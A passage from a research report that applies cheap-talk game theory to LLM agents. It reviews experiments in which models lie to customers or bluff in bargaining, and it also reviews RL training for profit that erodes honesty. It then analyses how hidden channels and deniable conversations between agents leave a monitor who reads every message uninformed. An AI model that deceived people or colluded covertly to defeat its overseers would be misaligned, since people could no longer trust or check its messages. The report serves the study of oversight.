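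Llama did badly when grouped with other models. A single Llama agent earned 0.82 among four GPT agents, who averaged 2.37, and 0.02 among four Claude agents, who averaged 2.62. When the others promised to order the cheap meal, Llama ordered it too, so it seems to have treated announcements as commitments. It did even worse when it spoke last, after reading every other announcement, earning 0.23 among GPT agents and −0.10 among Claude agents. Extra messages can harm a credulous receiver but never a rational one, which can ignore them.

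### Talk among agents who want to cooperate

Costless messages should work better in a Stag Hunt, where the players' interests mostly agree. In the four-player version, each player gets 10 if all hunt stag. A player who hunts stag without the full group gets nothing. A player who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the others do, so nobody gains by falsely saying "stag".

Madmoun and Lahlou (2026), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, found that letting each agent broadcast a single word raised cooperation from 0% to 48.3%. A 2025 preprint of the paper reported 96.7% for groups of four different models, and later work still quotes that figure. Both versions support the claim that a one-word message can help agents coordinate, but they differ on how much it helps.

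El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, added a liar to the same game, an agent that always broadcast "stag" and always hunted hare. Their main groups combined Mixtral-8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3, and further groups included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each group played five rounds and saw the full history. Without a liar, all four agents hunted stag in 77% of rounds. With a liar, full cooperation was impossible, so the interesting result is how the other agents reacted.

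| Share of other agents hunting stag | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No liar | 98% | 91% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| One agent that always lies | 98% | 43% | 43% | 27% | 38% |
| Two agents that always lie | 100% | 23% | 30% | 30% | 33% |
| One agent that hunts hare half the time | 97% | 62% | 50% | 48% | 48% |

With these payoffs, hunting stag is worthwhile only if the chance that all three others join in is above 30% (calculated here). Against a constant liar that chance is zero, yet over a third of the other agents were still hunting stag in the last round. The other agents averaged 1.5 per round, when they could have earned 3 by ignoring every message and hunting hare. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hare for good after the first betrayal, while Qwen and Llama usually kept trying for stag. El Mir and colleagues call these stable types,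 but GPT-4o switched quickly in groups of four and was more persistent in groups of five and six.

In rounds with no liar, the same researchers restricted which messages each agent could see. When the prompt told agents in a ring that they could read only their two neighbors' messages, they reached full cooperation in 5% of rounds. Under the same restriction without the explanation, they did so in 100%. The drop apparently came from knowing about the restriction, not from missing the messages. However, the prompt without the explanation also left out the number of players. Even when every agent could see all messages, full cooperation was 70% with the longer prompt and 100% with the shorter one, so wording accounts for some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

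Messages can also change behavior without informing anyone. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of four games, ranging from the Prisoner's Dilemma to one with no conflict. They used small versions of four open models (Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2, with 7 to 9 billion parameters each) and presented each game in six settings, such as business or international relations. Without messages, agents changed their action between rounds 63.8% of the time. When each agent could send one sentence before acting, the rate fell to 18.9%. Behavior became significantly steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, and less steady in five.

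Much of the drop came from Qwen and Granite, which without messages alternated almost mechanically between the two actions, even when one was clearly better. The researchers also replayed earlier decisions with the partner's message replaced by different text. For Qwen, the real message reduced predicted switching by 12.9 percentage points, and unrelated text reduced it by 7.4. For Falcon, unrelated text reduced it about as much as the real message. Payoffs rose when agents could talk, but steadier play is weak evidence that they learned anything from one another.

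*Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lorè and Heydari, 2026), an earlier study of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same four models, also found steadier play when agents could send messages. But it measured how smoothly the average rate of cooperation moved, and that average can stay steady even if individual agents switch between cooperating and defecting every round.

### Trained honesty or missing incentives

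Models may reveal so much in the sender's role because training has made them more honest than the self-interested sender the theory assumes. Or they may be able to exploit a listener but have had no reward for doing so.

Some models refuse to lie even when lying would help the company they work for. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models as customer-service agents. Each model first answered a neutral question to confirm that it knew what the customer was owed, such as a refund, and then received a business reason to deny it but no instruction to lie. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 never lied, and Claude Opus 4.8 lied in at most 1.6% of cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in 52% to 54% of cases, and the average across all 18 models was about a quarter. Further training for honesty reduced lying.

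But honesty in one setting doesn't carry over to another. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026), a buyer and a seller exchanged offers and messages for up to six rounds. GPT-5.2, acting as judge, rated honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full helpfulness, with 2 for withholding information without lying. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B all averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 when only they knew both sides' price limits. So GPT-5.5, which never lied to customers, was misleading when it bargained. Perhaps it treats bluffing about a price as a normal part of bargaining, but denying a refund as fraud.

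*Evolving Deception* (2026) found that five models acting as bidding agents, including GPT-5, deceived in 84% to 94% of single-turn bids, although their instructions didn't mention deception. Trained honesty is therefore at best a partial explanation, and it doesn't explain why the prompt about honesty left "state plus bias" unchanged.

The best evidence on incentives comes from the next experiment by Miceli-Barone and colleagues. They trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to make rewarded behavior more likely. The reward was based only on the model's bargaining profit, so honesty and deception were neither rewarded nor penalized directly.

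- Trained buyers moved the price in their favor by about 0.45 of the gap between the two sides' limits, and their honesty score fell by 0.35.
- Trained sellers moved it by 0.35 to 0.47, and their honesty fell by up to 0.72. In one version, the average price was above the untrained buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money by trading.

The researchers then removed the messages and left only the offers. The trained buyers' advantage fell from 0.217 to 0.012 in that test, so it had depended on what they wrote. Trained sellers kept their price advantage but closed only 2.5% of deals instead of 63%. When buyer and seller trained together, prices favored the seller, and the pair closed fewer deals than before training.

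Incentives don't always increase deception. In the customer-service tests, rewarding answers that favored the company did not significantly increase lying, although those experiments were small. Claude and GPT-5.2 made more truthful announcements as they saw the results of earlier rounds. Profit seems to encourage deception mainly where deception works. Still, a lack of incentives explains the sender benchmark results better than trained honesty does, because the models there received no reward and had no listener they could gain from fooling.

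None of these experiments trains a language model on Crawford and Sobel's payoffs with a receiver that also learns, which would be a more direct test. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which simpler learning agents played Crawford and Sobel's game and conveyed less as the bias grew. Cheng and You (2025) come closer with a language model in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, where they trained Llama-3.2-3B to shift another model's opinion on a seven-point scale. Over three rounds of messages, its average effect rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points, and it also improved against two models it had not trained with. But the claims were matters of opinion, so the experiment can't show whether the messages became less true, and the receiver never learned to discount them.

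In a persuasion game in *Verification Required* (2026), models in the receiver's role grew more pessimistic as the sender's messages became less credible. Models that were good at persuading tended to be poor at judging others' messages, so a model's skill as a sender is weak evidence of how well it would protect itself as an outsider.

The two models that researchers trained for profit or persuasion are small, and Qwen3-8B ran with its reasoning switched off. The strongest models without such training, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, had successors by December 2026. All of these senders had to pursue their interests through the open message, but researchers have shown that recent models can hide information in text that a monitor reads.

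## What a hidden channel does to the open message

An agent that hides a message for one reader in a text that others also read is speaking to two audiences. Even without a hidden channel, a second audience can make a sender more or less honest with the first, and Farrell and Gibbons (1989) worked out when each happens in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*. They compared purely public talk with purely private talk. A hidden channel combines the two, and their model needs only a small extension to cover it.

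### Two receivers and one message

Suppose one agent, the sender, knows which of two suppliers, North or South, has parts in stock. Two other agents, the receivers, need parts, and each must pick one supplier to visit. The sender can tell them where the parts are, but its message is cheap talk. For now, both receivers read the same text. Later, only one of them will be able to read hidden messages, so we call that one the insider and the other the outsider.

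Each receiver wants to find the parts and doesn't care what the other does. The sender's payoff is the sum of what it gets from each of them:

| | Parts are at North | Parts are at South |
|---|---|---|
| Insider picks the right supplier | *v*₁ | *v*₂ |
| Outsider picks the right supplier | *w*₁ | *w*₂ |

The sender gets 0 when a receiver picks the wrong supplier, so a negative number means the sender prefers that the receiver pick the wrong one, perhaps because the two compete.

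Suppose the sender talks to the insider alone and the insider believes what it hears. The sender gets *v*₁ for telling the truth if the parts are at North and *v*₂ if they are at South, and it gets 0 for lying in either case. Honest private talk is therefore an equilibrium only if neither *v*₁ nor *v*₂ is negative. The same condition applies to *w*₁ and *w*₂ when the sender talks privately with the outsider.

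In public, both receivers hear the same thing, so a sender they believe sends both to the right supplier or both to the wrong one. It can't help one and mislead the other. Honest public talk is an equilibrium if

*v*₁ + *w*₁ ≥ 0 and *v*₂ + *w*₂ ≥ 0

Babbling is an equilibrium too, whatever the payoffs.

A sender who would be honest with each receiver in private would also be honest with both in public, because the sender's gain from public honesty is the sum of the two private gains, and neither is negative. But a sender who is honest in public may not be honest with each receiver in private. Farrell and Gibbons describe three situations in which a second audience affects whether the sender is honest.

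- **One-sided discipline.** The sender would be honest with only one of the receivers in private, but it is honest in public. For example, a firm may always want to scare off a potential competitor, so its private warnings to that competitor are worthless. If the firm cares more about what investors believe, and has reason to be honest with them, the competitor can learn something from its public statements.
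- **Mutual discipline.** The sender would be honest with neither receiver in private, but it is honest in public. A firm wants its bond raters to think that profits are high and its union to think that they are low. When both are listening, the two temptations can cancel out.
- **Subversion.** The sender would be honest with one receiver in private, but the other's presence prevents it. The writer of a letter of recommendation may be less frank if the candidate will read it.

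In the two remaining situations, the sender is honest everywhere or nowhere.

### Adding a hidden message

Suppose the sender can also attach a hidden message that only the insider can read. Sending it does not itself lower the sender's payoff, and the outsider cannot detect it but knows the channel exists. Farrell and Gibbons did not study this game, so the analysis and figures in this section are original to this report.

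For any given open message, the outsider's choice is already settled, because the outsider sees nothing else. The hidden message can affect only the insider's choice, so only *v*₁ and *v*₂ matter when the sender writes it. It is ordinary cheap talk between two parties, and there are three possibilities:

- If *v*₁ and *v*₂ are both positive, the sender wants the insider to find the parts, and the insider can believe the hidden message.
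- If one is positive and the other negative, the sender wants the insider at the same supplier wherever the parts are. It would write whatever sends the insider there, so the insider learns nothing.
- If both are negative, the sender always wants to mislead the insider, who again has no reason to listen.

Once the insider learns the truth from hidden messages, the open message affects only the outsider. The sender then considers only *w*₁ and *w*₂, rather than the sums that kept public talk honest.

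The next table gives average payoffs for three senders. The two suppliers are equally likely to have the parts, so a receiver with no information is right half the time. Each receiver gets 1 for finding the parts and 0 otherwise.

| Sender's payoffs | Channel | Sender | Insider | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *v* = (3, 3), *w* = (−1, −1) | Open only | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| | Open and hidden | 2.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
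| *v* = (3, −1), *w* = (−1, 3) | Open only | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| | Open and hidden | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| *v* = (1, 1), *w* = (−3, −3) | Open only | −1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| | Open and hidden | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

#### A valuable partner and a minor competitor

With *v* = (3, 3) and *w* = (−1, −1), the sender gains 3 when the insider finds the parts and loses 1 when the outsider does. It tells the truth in public because informing both gives it 3 − 1 = 2, while misleading both gives it 0. The outsider gets honest information only because the insider reads the same message.

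With a hidden channel, the sender gets its 3 whatever it writes openly. If the outsider believed the open message, the sender could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by lying. An outsider who understands this stops believing the message. It also can't gain by doing the opposite of what it reads, because the sender would then write the truth.

The same holds for any code the sender might use in the open text. Suppose the outsider were more likely to visit North after some open messages than after others. The sender would choose the message that made a visit to North least likely if the parts were there, and the one that made it most likely if they were at South. An outsider who received the first message could then infer that the parts were at North and should go there, which contradicts the assumption that this message made a visit to North least likely.

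The result is information collapse. As long as the insider learns the truth from hidden messages, no open message can change what the outsider does, and an observer who understood every word of the open text would learn nothing from it.

#### A sender that wants to split the receivers

With *v* = (3, −1) and *w* = (−1, 3), the sender wants the insider to visit North and the outsider to visit South, wherever the parts are. It would not be honest with either of them in private. When it addresses both publicly, it is honest, because telling the truth gets it 2 in both states and lying gets it 0.

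A hidden channel changes nothing here if the insider is sensible. The sender would like to write "North" in every hidden message, so those messages carry no information, and the insider can already get honest information from the open text. As long as the insider relies on the open text, the sender can't separate the two receivers, and the outsider keeps its honest information too.

#### A dangerous competitor

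With *v* = (1, 1) and *w* = (−3, −3), the sender loses more by helping the outsider than it gains by helping the insider. Honest public messages would give it a payoff of 1 − 3 = −2, so the open message carries no information even without a hidden channel. A hidden channel lets the sender inform the insider alone. The outsider is no worse off than before, unless the insider's success harms it, which the model doesn't include.

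After the hidden channel opens, both receivers get exactly what they get in the case with the minor competitor. But the channel deprived the outsider of the truth only in that case, since here the outsider never had it. We can therefore tell whether a hidden channel has harmed outsiders only if we know what the sender would have told them without it.

A hidden message is also cheap talk, and it harms the outsider only if the insider has reason to believe it. Even then, the open message loses its value only if the insider's presence kept the sender honest. For instance, if *v* = (3, 3) and *w* = (1, 1), the sender has no reason to lie to anyone, with or without a hidden channel.

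It also matters who can read the hidden message. A hidden channel is dangerous when it connects the sender to the receiver whose trust the sender needs. Suppose instead that the minor competitor could read the hidden message and the valuable partner could not, so that *v* = (−1, −1) and *w* = (3, 3). The sender would want to use the hidden channel to mislead the competitor, so the competitor would ignore it, and the open message would stay honest.

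### Why an insider would start to listen

Honest open talk is still an equilibrium even when the insider is a valuable partner, so the collapse isn't inevitable. Suppose the insider ignores every hidden message and relies on the open one. The sender then gains nothing by writing hidden messages, and it gets 2 from honest open talk and 0 from lying. The insider finds the parts every time, so it has no reason to change its strategy either.

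But this equilibrium is fragile. Suppose the parts are at North, and the sender writes "South" openly but sends the hidden message "The parts are at North, whatever I write openly." If the insider believes the hidden message, the sender gets 3 from the insider and 0 from the misled outsider, which is better than 2. If the parts were at South, the same messages would send the insider to the wrong supplier and the outsider to the right one, and the sender would get −1. The sender gains from the hidden claim only if it is true, so the claim is a credible neologism in Farrell's sense, and the insider has good reason to believe it.

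The sender and the insider could also agree beforehand to use the hidden channel, which would raise the sender's average payoff from 2 to 2.5. The insider finds the parts either way, so it has no reason to refuse, and a small share of the sender's gain would give it a reason to accept. Nobody has to enforce the agreement, because once the outsider has stopped listening, the sender does best by telling the insider the truth and the insider does best by believing it. Two agents who can exchange an undetectable hidden message have probably already coordinated in some way, since such a message requires a shared secret.

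The hidden claim is not credible when the sender wants the receivers to go to different places. If both receivers believed what they read, that sender would get a payoff of 3 by writing "South" openly and "The parts are at North" in secret, wherever the parts are. Because the sender would make the same claim in either state, the insider can't learn from it where the parts are. The insider also wouldn't agree to rely on such messages, because it would then miss the parts half the time.

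Suppose the insider would visit North if it had no information, perhaps because a wasted trip to South is expensive. The same sender could instead write "South" openly and secretly add, "Take no notice of my open message." The sender gains from this in either state, so its request truthfully signals that the open message is uninformative and also passes Farrell's test. The insider can protect itself by always ignoring hidden messages, and it has every reason to, because it does better with honest open messages.

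Farrell and Gibbons found a related problem without any hidden channel. In their example, a boss knows which of two employees will get a promotion and wants both to stay with the firm. If each would stay when in doubt, the boss does best by saying nothing. The sender that wants to split the receivers is in the same position if an uninformed insider would visit North and an uninformed outsider would visit South. It then gets 3 in both states by staying silent and only 2 by being honest. So the second row of the table shows that open talk can stay honest despite a hidden channel, but not that the sender will want to talk.

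When the payoffs don't create this conflict, Farrell and Gibbons expect informative talk wherever it is possible. With one receiver and two actions, honest talk lets the sender get the receiver to take either action, including the one the receiver would take under babbling, so the sender is no worse off than under babbling in any state. By this argument, a sender with a valuable partner and a dangerous competitor should use a hidden channel as soon as it has one.

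### An outsider who isn't sure

Outsiders will rarely know whether a hidden channel exists. Return to the sender with a valuable partner and a minor competitor, and suppose that the sender and the insider share a hidden channel with probability *q*. They know whether they do, but the outsider knows only *q*. (This calculation is also made here.)

A sender without a hidden channel writes an honest open message, while a sender with one tells the insider the truth in secret and writes the opposite openly. If the sender has a hidden channel with probability *q*, the open message is right with probability 1 − *q*. When *q* is below ½, the outsider still does best by believing the message. Its expected payoff is then 1 − *q*, or 0.8 at *q* = 0.2, compared with ½ from guessing. Once *q* reaches ½, the open message carries no information. If open messages were wrong more than half the time, the outsider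 could gain by doing the opposite, so a sender with a hidden channel openly tells the truth just often enough to make open messages right exactly half the time.

The open message thus loses value gradually as suspicion grows, until it has none. An operator who lowers the chance of a hidden channel from 40% to 10% raises the outsider's payoff from 0.6 to 0.9, but lowering it from 90% to 60% does not change the payoff. Doubt about the channel also changes the kind of harm, because an outsider who knows that the channel exists is merely uninformed, while one who thinks it unlikely will sometimes act on a lie.

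### When there are many states

With only two states, the sender reveals either everything or nothing, unless it randomizes. Goltsman and Pavlov (2011), in *How to talk to multiple audiences*, extended Crawford and Sobel's model, where messages can be more or less precise, to two receivers. Their results carry over to the earlier example of an agent that knows a computing job's need θ. Suppose two agents each allot resources to the job from budgets of their own. Each wants to allot θ, but the sender wants the insider to allot θ + *b*₁ and the outsider to allot θ + *b*₂. (Goltsman and Pavlov give the biases to the receivers, which reverses the direction of the sender's exaggeration but changes nothing else.)

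In private, the sender talks to each receiver as if the other did not exist. In public, both receivers hear the same message and allot the same amount *a*, so the sender's total loss is

(*a* − θ − *b*₁)² + (*a* − θ − *b*₂)² = 2(*a* − θ − *b̄*)² + ½(*b*₁ − *b*₂)²

where *b̄* is the average of the two biases. The last term doesn't depend on the message, so the sender behaves as if it were talking to a single receiver with the average bias. Biases of −½ and ½ average to zero, for example, so the sender can reveal θ exactly in public although it could tell neither receiver anything in private. That is mutual discipline in its purest form.

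If the sender has a hidden channel to the insider and no bias toward the insider (*b*₁ = 0), it always tells the insider the exact value of θ. The open message then serves only the outsider, and the sender's full bias toward the outsider affects it. The next table uses Goltsman and Pavlov's formulas to compare the outsider's average squared error in the most informative equilibrium before and after the hidden channel is added.

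| Bias toward the outsider | Average bias | Outsider's loss, open message only | Outsider's loss, insider told everything in secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.0132 | 0.0263 |
| 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.0263 | 0.0464 |
| 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.0352 | 0.0784 |
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.0433 | 0.0833 |
| 0.50 or more | 0.25 or more | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

A loss of 0.0833 means the outsider learns nothing. At a bias of 0.08, the hidden channel doubles the outsider's error but leaves the open message with some content. At 0.24, the open message can convey only whether the job needs less or more than 0.02, which is close to useless. From 0.25 on, it conveys nothing. At 0.5 or more, the sender's bias toward the outsider would make the open message uninformative even without the hidden channel, as with the dangerous competitor, so the channel removes no information.

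#### A sender can lose too

The sender profited from the collapse in the two-state example with a valuable partner, but it may not when there are many states. Goltsman and Pavlov show that when *b*₁ = 0 and *b*₂ is only a little above ¼, the sender expects to do better with public talk than with private talk. In an earlier version, *How to Talk to Multiple Audiences* (Goltsman and Pavlov, 2008), the sender's preference switches at a *b*₂ of about 0.289. Below that, the sender loses more from the outsider's ignorance than it gains from telling the insider everything.

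Such a sender would like to prove that it has no hidden channel. Promising not to use one wouldn't help, because once the sender knows θ, it would rather tell the insider the exact value in secret and exaggerate in public, and the outsider knows this.

#### Keeping some things from the insider

Goltsman and Pavlov also found equilibria in which a sender uses open and private messages together and does better than with either alone. In their first example, the biases are 0 toward one receiver and ¼ toward the other. Put in terms of the computing job, it works like this:

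1. The sender announces openly whether the job needs less or more than 0.268.
2. If it needs less, the sender tells the insider the exact figure in private.
3. If it needs more, the sender tells the insider nothing further.

The sender wants the outsider to allot more, so it is tempted to exaggerate. But if it claims "more", it gives up the chance to inform the insider exactly, so it keeps the open message honest. The sender's average loss is 0.129, compared with 0.135 when all talk is public and 0.146 when all talk is private. Even the outsider, which can't read the private channel, does slightly better than with public talk alone, with a loss of 0.0343 instead of 0.0365 (calculated here).

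It's hard to see what would sustain this arrangement if the private channel were hidden and effortless to use. After announcing "more", the sender wants to tell the insider the exact figure, and the insider wants to hear it. Goltsman and Pavlov acknowledge that one might call the equilibrium unnatural for this reason. They also show that if the sender always tells the insider everything, the open message can no longer convey anything to the outsider. An operator who saw all private messages could perhaps enforce the silence, but nobody can enforce it on a channel they can't detect.

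In a second example, the sender has a bias of ¼ toward both receivers, so neither public nor private talk can convey anything by itself. With both, the sender can announce openly whether the job is extreme, meaning that it needs less than 0.068 or more than 0.979, and tell only the insider which extreme it is. Falsely claiming the high extreme raises the insider's allotment to 0.99 but lowers the outsider's to 0.26, because the outsider knows that most extreme jobs are small. This trade-off removes the sender's incentive to exaggerate. The outsider's loss falls slightly, from 0.083 to about 0.078 (calculated here), but this gain disappears if the outsider also learns which extreme it is.

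These constructions don't seem to have a useful counterpart with only two states. Goltsman and Pavlov added private messages to the public ones in Farrell and Gibbons's model, and for every equilibrium they found, a purely public or purely private equilibrium was equivalent or better for everyone. The three numerical cases are therefore a reasonable guide to the two-state model, though Goltsman and Pavlov don't present their finding as a theorem.

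#### Two audiences that silence each other

In both Farrell and Gibbons's model and Goltsman and Pavlov's, a sender who can inform each receiver in private can also convey something in public. This result depends on the details of the models. In a master's thesis, *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, McLean (2008) added a third possible state to Farrell and Gibbons's model and found cases of "mutual subversion", in which the sender can tell each receiver something in private but can tell them nothing when addressing them together. In McLean's example, a person presents a plan to two potential sponsors who both support its general aim but have opposite views on how to carry it out.

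In such a case, the open message conveys nothing even without a hidden channel, so adding a hidden channel to one sponsor informs that sponsor without reducing what the other learns. An honest private line to the other sponsor would also help. A rule that makes agents say everything in public can therefore leave the sponsors less informed, even when both could have trusted the sender in private.

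### How people handle two audiences

The argument for information collapse assumes that senders adjust their messages to who is listening and that receivers anticipate this. Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, tested both assumptions with 48 Princeton students. Each student first played 18 rounds with one sender and one receiver, then 20 rounds with one sender and two receivers who saw the same message. A computer tossed a coin, the sender reported heads or tails, and each receiver chose between two actions. Roles and groups changed at random every round.

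The payoffs reproduced Farrell and Gibbons's five situations. For one-sided discipline, the sender earned 25 points when the first receiver acted correctly and 15 when the second acted wrongly, so the second receiver was in the same position as the outsider with the valuable partner. For subversion, the sender earned 10 points instead of 25 when the first receiver acted correctly. The next table shows how often senders told the truth and how often receivers took the action that would be best if the message were true. Both rates should be 50% where the theory predicts no communication.

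| Situation | True in private (to first, to second receiver) | True in public | Predicted in public | First receiver believes in public | Second receiver believes in public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | 97%, 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% | 97% |
| One-sided discipline | 96%, 72% | 92% | 100% | 97% | 17% |
| Mutual discipline | 43%, 63% | 94% | 100% | 95% | 92% |
| Subversion | 97%, 72% | 80% | 50% | 22% | 69% |
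| No communication | 72%, 63% | 56% | 50% | 55% | 70% |

In all ten comparisons between a private game and the corresponding public one, the theory correctly predicted whether senders' honesty would rise, fall or stay about the same. The result was clearest under mutual discipline, where senders told the truth about half the time in private and 94% of the time in public. Under subversion, however, senders were more honest than predicted.

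Receivers matched the theory less often, in eight of the ten comparisons. The worst mismatch was for the second receiver under one-sided discipline. Senders told the truth 92% of the time, but these receivers acted on the message only 17% of the time. If their trust was unrelated to whether a particular message was true, they were right in only about 22% of cases (calculated here), while random guessing would have been right in half. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that these receivers looked at their own conflict with the sender and overlooked the first receiver, whose presence made the sender truthful.

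Mistakes became rarer with practice, and receivers learned fastest in the games where their own conflict with the sender was a poor guide to the game as a whole. With 64 public messages per situation, the percentages are fairly rough, but the gap between 92% and 17% is far too large to be due to chance. The journal version, *Cheap talk with multiple audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2014), adds evidence that some people are consistently truthful as senders and trusting as receivers.

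*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues, 2013) reports another experiment, which found a weaker effect. Public talk disciplined senders, but much less than the theory predicts. People also seemed to think fewer steps ahead when they spoke in public, apparently because a second receiver makes the game harder to reason about.

In Battaglini and Makarov's experiment, senders spoke either to one receiver or to both, and never had an open and a private message at the same time, so it doesn't directly test the collapse. It supports the part of the argument about senders, because they did adjust to their audience. It gives less support to the idea that outsiders promptly stop believing a message that is no longer informative. People who overlook the audience that keeps a sender honest may also fail to notice when a hidden channel has removed that audience's influence,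 and the sender can deceive them until they do.

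## Why reading every message may not be enough

An outsider loses out when the open message stops being informative. *Subversive Conversations* (Antic, Chakraborty and Harbaugh, 2025) proves that two agents can defeat an observer without any hidden channel, even when the observer reads every message and understands it as well as they do. This observer seems to have an easier job than the outsider, because it only has to object when the agents appear to have acted against its interests.

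### Two managers and a mine

In their example, two managers with the same interests must accept or reject a new mining project. One knows its economic benefit and the other its environmental cost. Each figure is 0, ½ or 1 with equal probability, independently of the other. A project is good if the benefit exceeds the cost, mediocre if the two are equal, and bad if the cost is higher. The managers want to accept good and mediocre projects. The public, the observer here, wants only good ones. It objects to an acceptance if the project is less than 50% likely to be good.

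In private, the benefit manager would state her figure and the cost manager would decide. In public, that gets them into trouble. If the benefit manager says "0" and the cost manager accepts, the cost must be 0 too, so everyone knows that the project is mediocre. The managers can avoid this by talking as follows:

1. If the benefit is ½, the benefit manager says so. Otherwise she asks her colleague, "What do you think?", which reveals only that the benefit is 0 or 1.
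2. If the cost manager has heard that the benefit is ½, she rejects the project when the cost is 1 and accepts it otherwise. If she has heard the question instead, she accepts when the cost is 0 and otherwise answers, "The cost is not low."
3. After that answer, the benefit manager rejects the project if the benefit is 0 and accepts it if the benefit is 1.

The conversation can end in five ways:

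| What the managers say | Decision | Projects that fit (benefit, cost) |
|---|---|---|
| "Medium benefit" | Reject | (½, 1) bad |
| "Medium benefit" | Accept | (½, 0) good, (½, ½) mediocre |
| "What do you think?" | Accept | (1, 0) good, (0, 0) mediocre |
| "What do you think?" "The cost is not low" | Reject | (0, ½) bad, (0, 1) bad |
| "What do you think?" "The cost is not low" | Accept | (1, ½) good, (1, 1) mediocre |

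The managers accept all the good and mediocre projects and reject all the bad ones, exactly as they would have done in private. But after every acceptance, the public thinks the project is as likely to be good as mediocre, so it has no grounds to object. Antic and colleagues call this requirement the deniability constraint. If *A* is the set of states in which both sides want to accept and *C* the set in which only the agents do, then after any conversation *h* that ends in acceptance,

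Pr(*A* | *h*) ≥ Pr(*C* | *h*)

The public also has no reason to step in earlier. Its belief at any point is an average of the beliefs it might hold at the end, and none of those would justify an objection. The managers therefore get the outcome they want even if the public listens live, or if it makes the final decision and the managers only recommend one.

Every statement in this conversation is true, so a penalty for lying would change nothing. At the end, one manager always knows whether an accepted project is good or mediocre but doesn't say which.

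Suppose the public scores 1 for each good project that goes ahead, −1 for each mediocre or bad one that does, and 0 for each rejection. Its average score is then zero, because the three good projects and the three mediocre ones cancel out. Reading every message therefore leaves the public no better off than if the managers never built anything. If it knew both figures and made the decision itself, it would average ⅓ (calculated here).

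The example is fragile, because a public that wanted slightly better than even odds would object to every acceptance. Other cases are less fragile. In an earlier version of the paper, Antic, Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2021) let the benefit and cost take any value between 0 and 1. The observer wants to accept if the benefit is at least as high as the cost, while the agents will tolerate a cost that exceeds the benefit by up to *c*. A suitable conversation exists for every *c* from 0 to 1. When *c* is below ½, there is one that doesn't expose the agents even if what the observer wants or believes changes slightly. A single plan for the conversation also provably works at every *c*, so two agents could reuse it even with an observer who doesn't know how biased they are.

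These theorems prove that such conversations exist, but they don't prove that two agents would find one. Before they start, the managers need to share a plan, or at least a custom about who reveals what and when.

### When deniability runs out

The agents can get the outcome they want only if the states in *A* are, in total, at least as likely as those in *C*. Otherwise, some acceptance will give the observer grounds to object. For a single agent that knew both figures, this condition would be enough. It could accept every project it liked without explanation, and the observer would learn only that the agent liked the project.

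Two agents that each know half the facts have to talk, and what they say can expose them to an observer. Antic and colleagues describe "dead ends", in which no conversation is safe, however long it lasts. In one example, each agent receives a good or a bad signal. The agents want to accept if at least one signal is good, but the observer wants them to accept only if both are.

Suppose each signal is good 90% of the time. Both are then good 81% of the time and exactly one is good 18% of the time (figures calculated here), so the observer has plenty of reason to trust an acceptance. An agent with a good signal can accept at once. But if it always does so, not accepting reveals that its signal is bad. If its partner then accepts, the observer knows that only one signal was good. The agents can make this inference less certain by sometimes holding back good news, but Antic and colleagues prove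 that the agents can't reach their preferred decision every time without giving the observer grounds to object.

Dead ends are weak protection for an observer because the agents can still usually get their preferred decision. If the first agent accepts when its own signal is good and rejects otherwise, the pair gets that decision 91% of the time, and the observer sees a 90% chance that both signals are good.

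The agents can even benefit from each knowing only one signal. If each signal is good only half the time, both are good 25% of the time and exactly one is good 50% of the time. An agent that knew both signals would want to accept whenever at least one was good, so the observer would object to every acceptance. But an agent that knows only its own signal can accept when that signal is good, because the other is then good with probability ½, which is just high enough for the observer to tolerate.

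The model rules out encryption, and its main results assume that one agent's facts are unrelated to the other's. Under these assumptions, the observer learns everything that one agent learns from the other's words. If the facts were related, each agent could use what it already knew to interpret the other's words, so plain statements could work as a code.

### A remark that means nothing by itself

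Cheng, Kim and Tam (2026) study such a code in *Secret Communication with Plausible Deniability*. A sender makes a public remark to a receiver, which then acts. Everyone also sees evidence about the state, such as a change in a share price. Only the sender and the receiver know how the remark relates to the evidence. The communication has to meet two requirements.

- **Secrecy.** Each possible remark is equally likely in every state, like Sally's remark to the two employers, so it is informative only in combination with the evidence.
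- **Plausible deniability.** The receiver must be able to defend whatever it does as a reasonable response to the public evidence alone. The observer doesn't know exactly what the receiver wants. It knows only that the receiver prefers higher actions in higher states, and which default action it would take with no evidence at all.

#### When a secret can pass at all

In *Perfect Secrecy in the Wild*, Cavounidis, Furlan and Georgiadis-Harris (2025) work out when a sender can meet the secrecy requirement and still tell the receiver everything. Suppose both know some side information *k* that others lack. A public remark can reveal the state θ to the receiver, and nothing at all to anyone else, if and only if

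Σ P(*k* | θ) ≤ 1 for every value of *k*

where the sum runs over all the states. To see why the condition is necessary, fix one value of *k*. A remark that tells the receiver the state is low can't also appear when the state is high and *k* is the same, so each state needs remarks of its own. Secrecy requires every remark to be as common in one state as in another. The remarks set aside for the different states therefore have to share a total probability of 1, and each state needs a share of at least P(*k* | θ).

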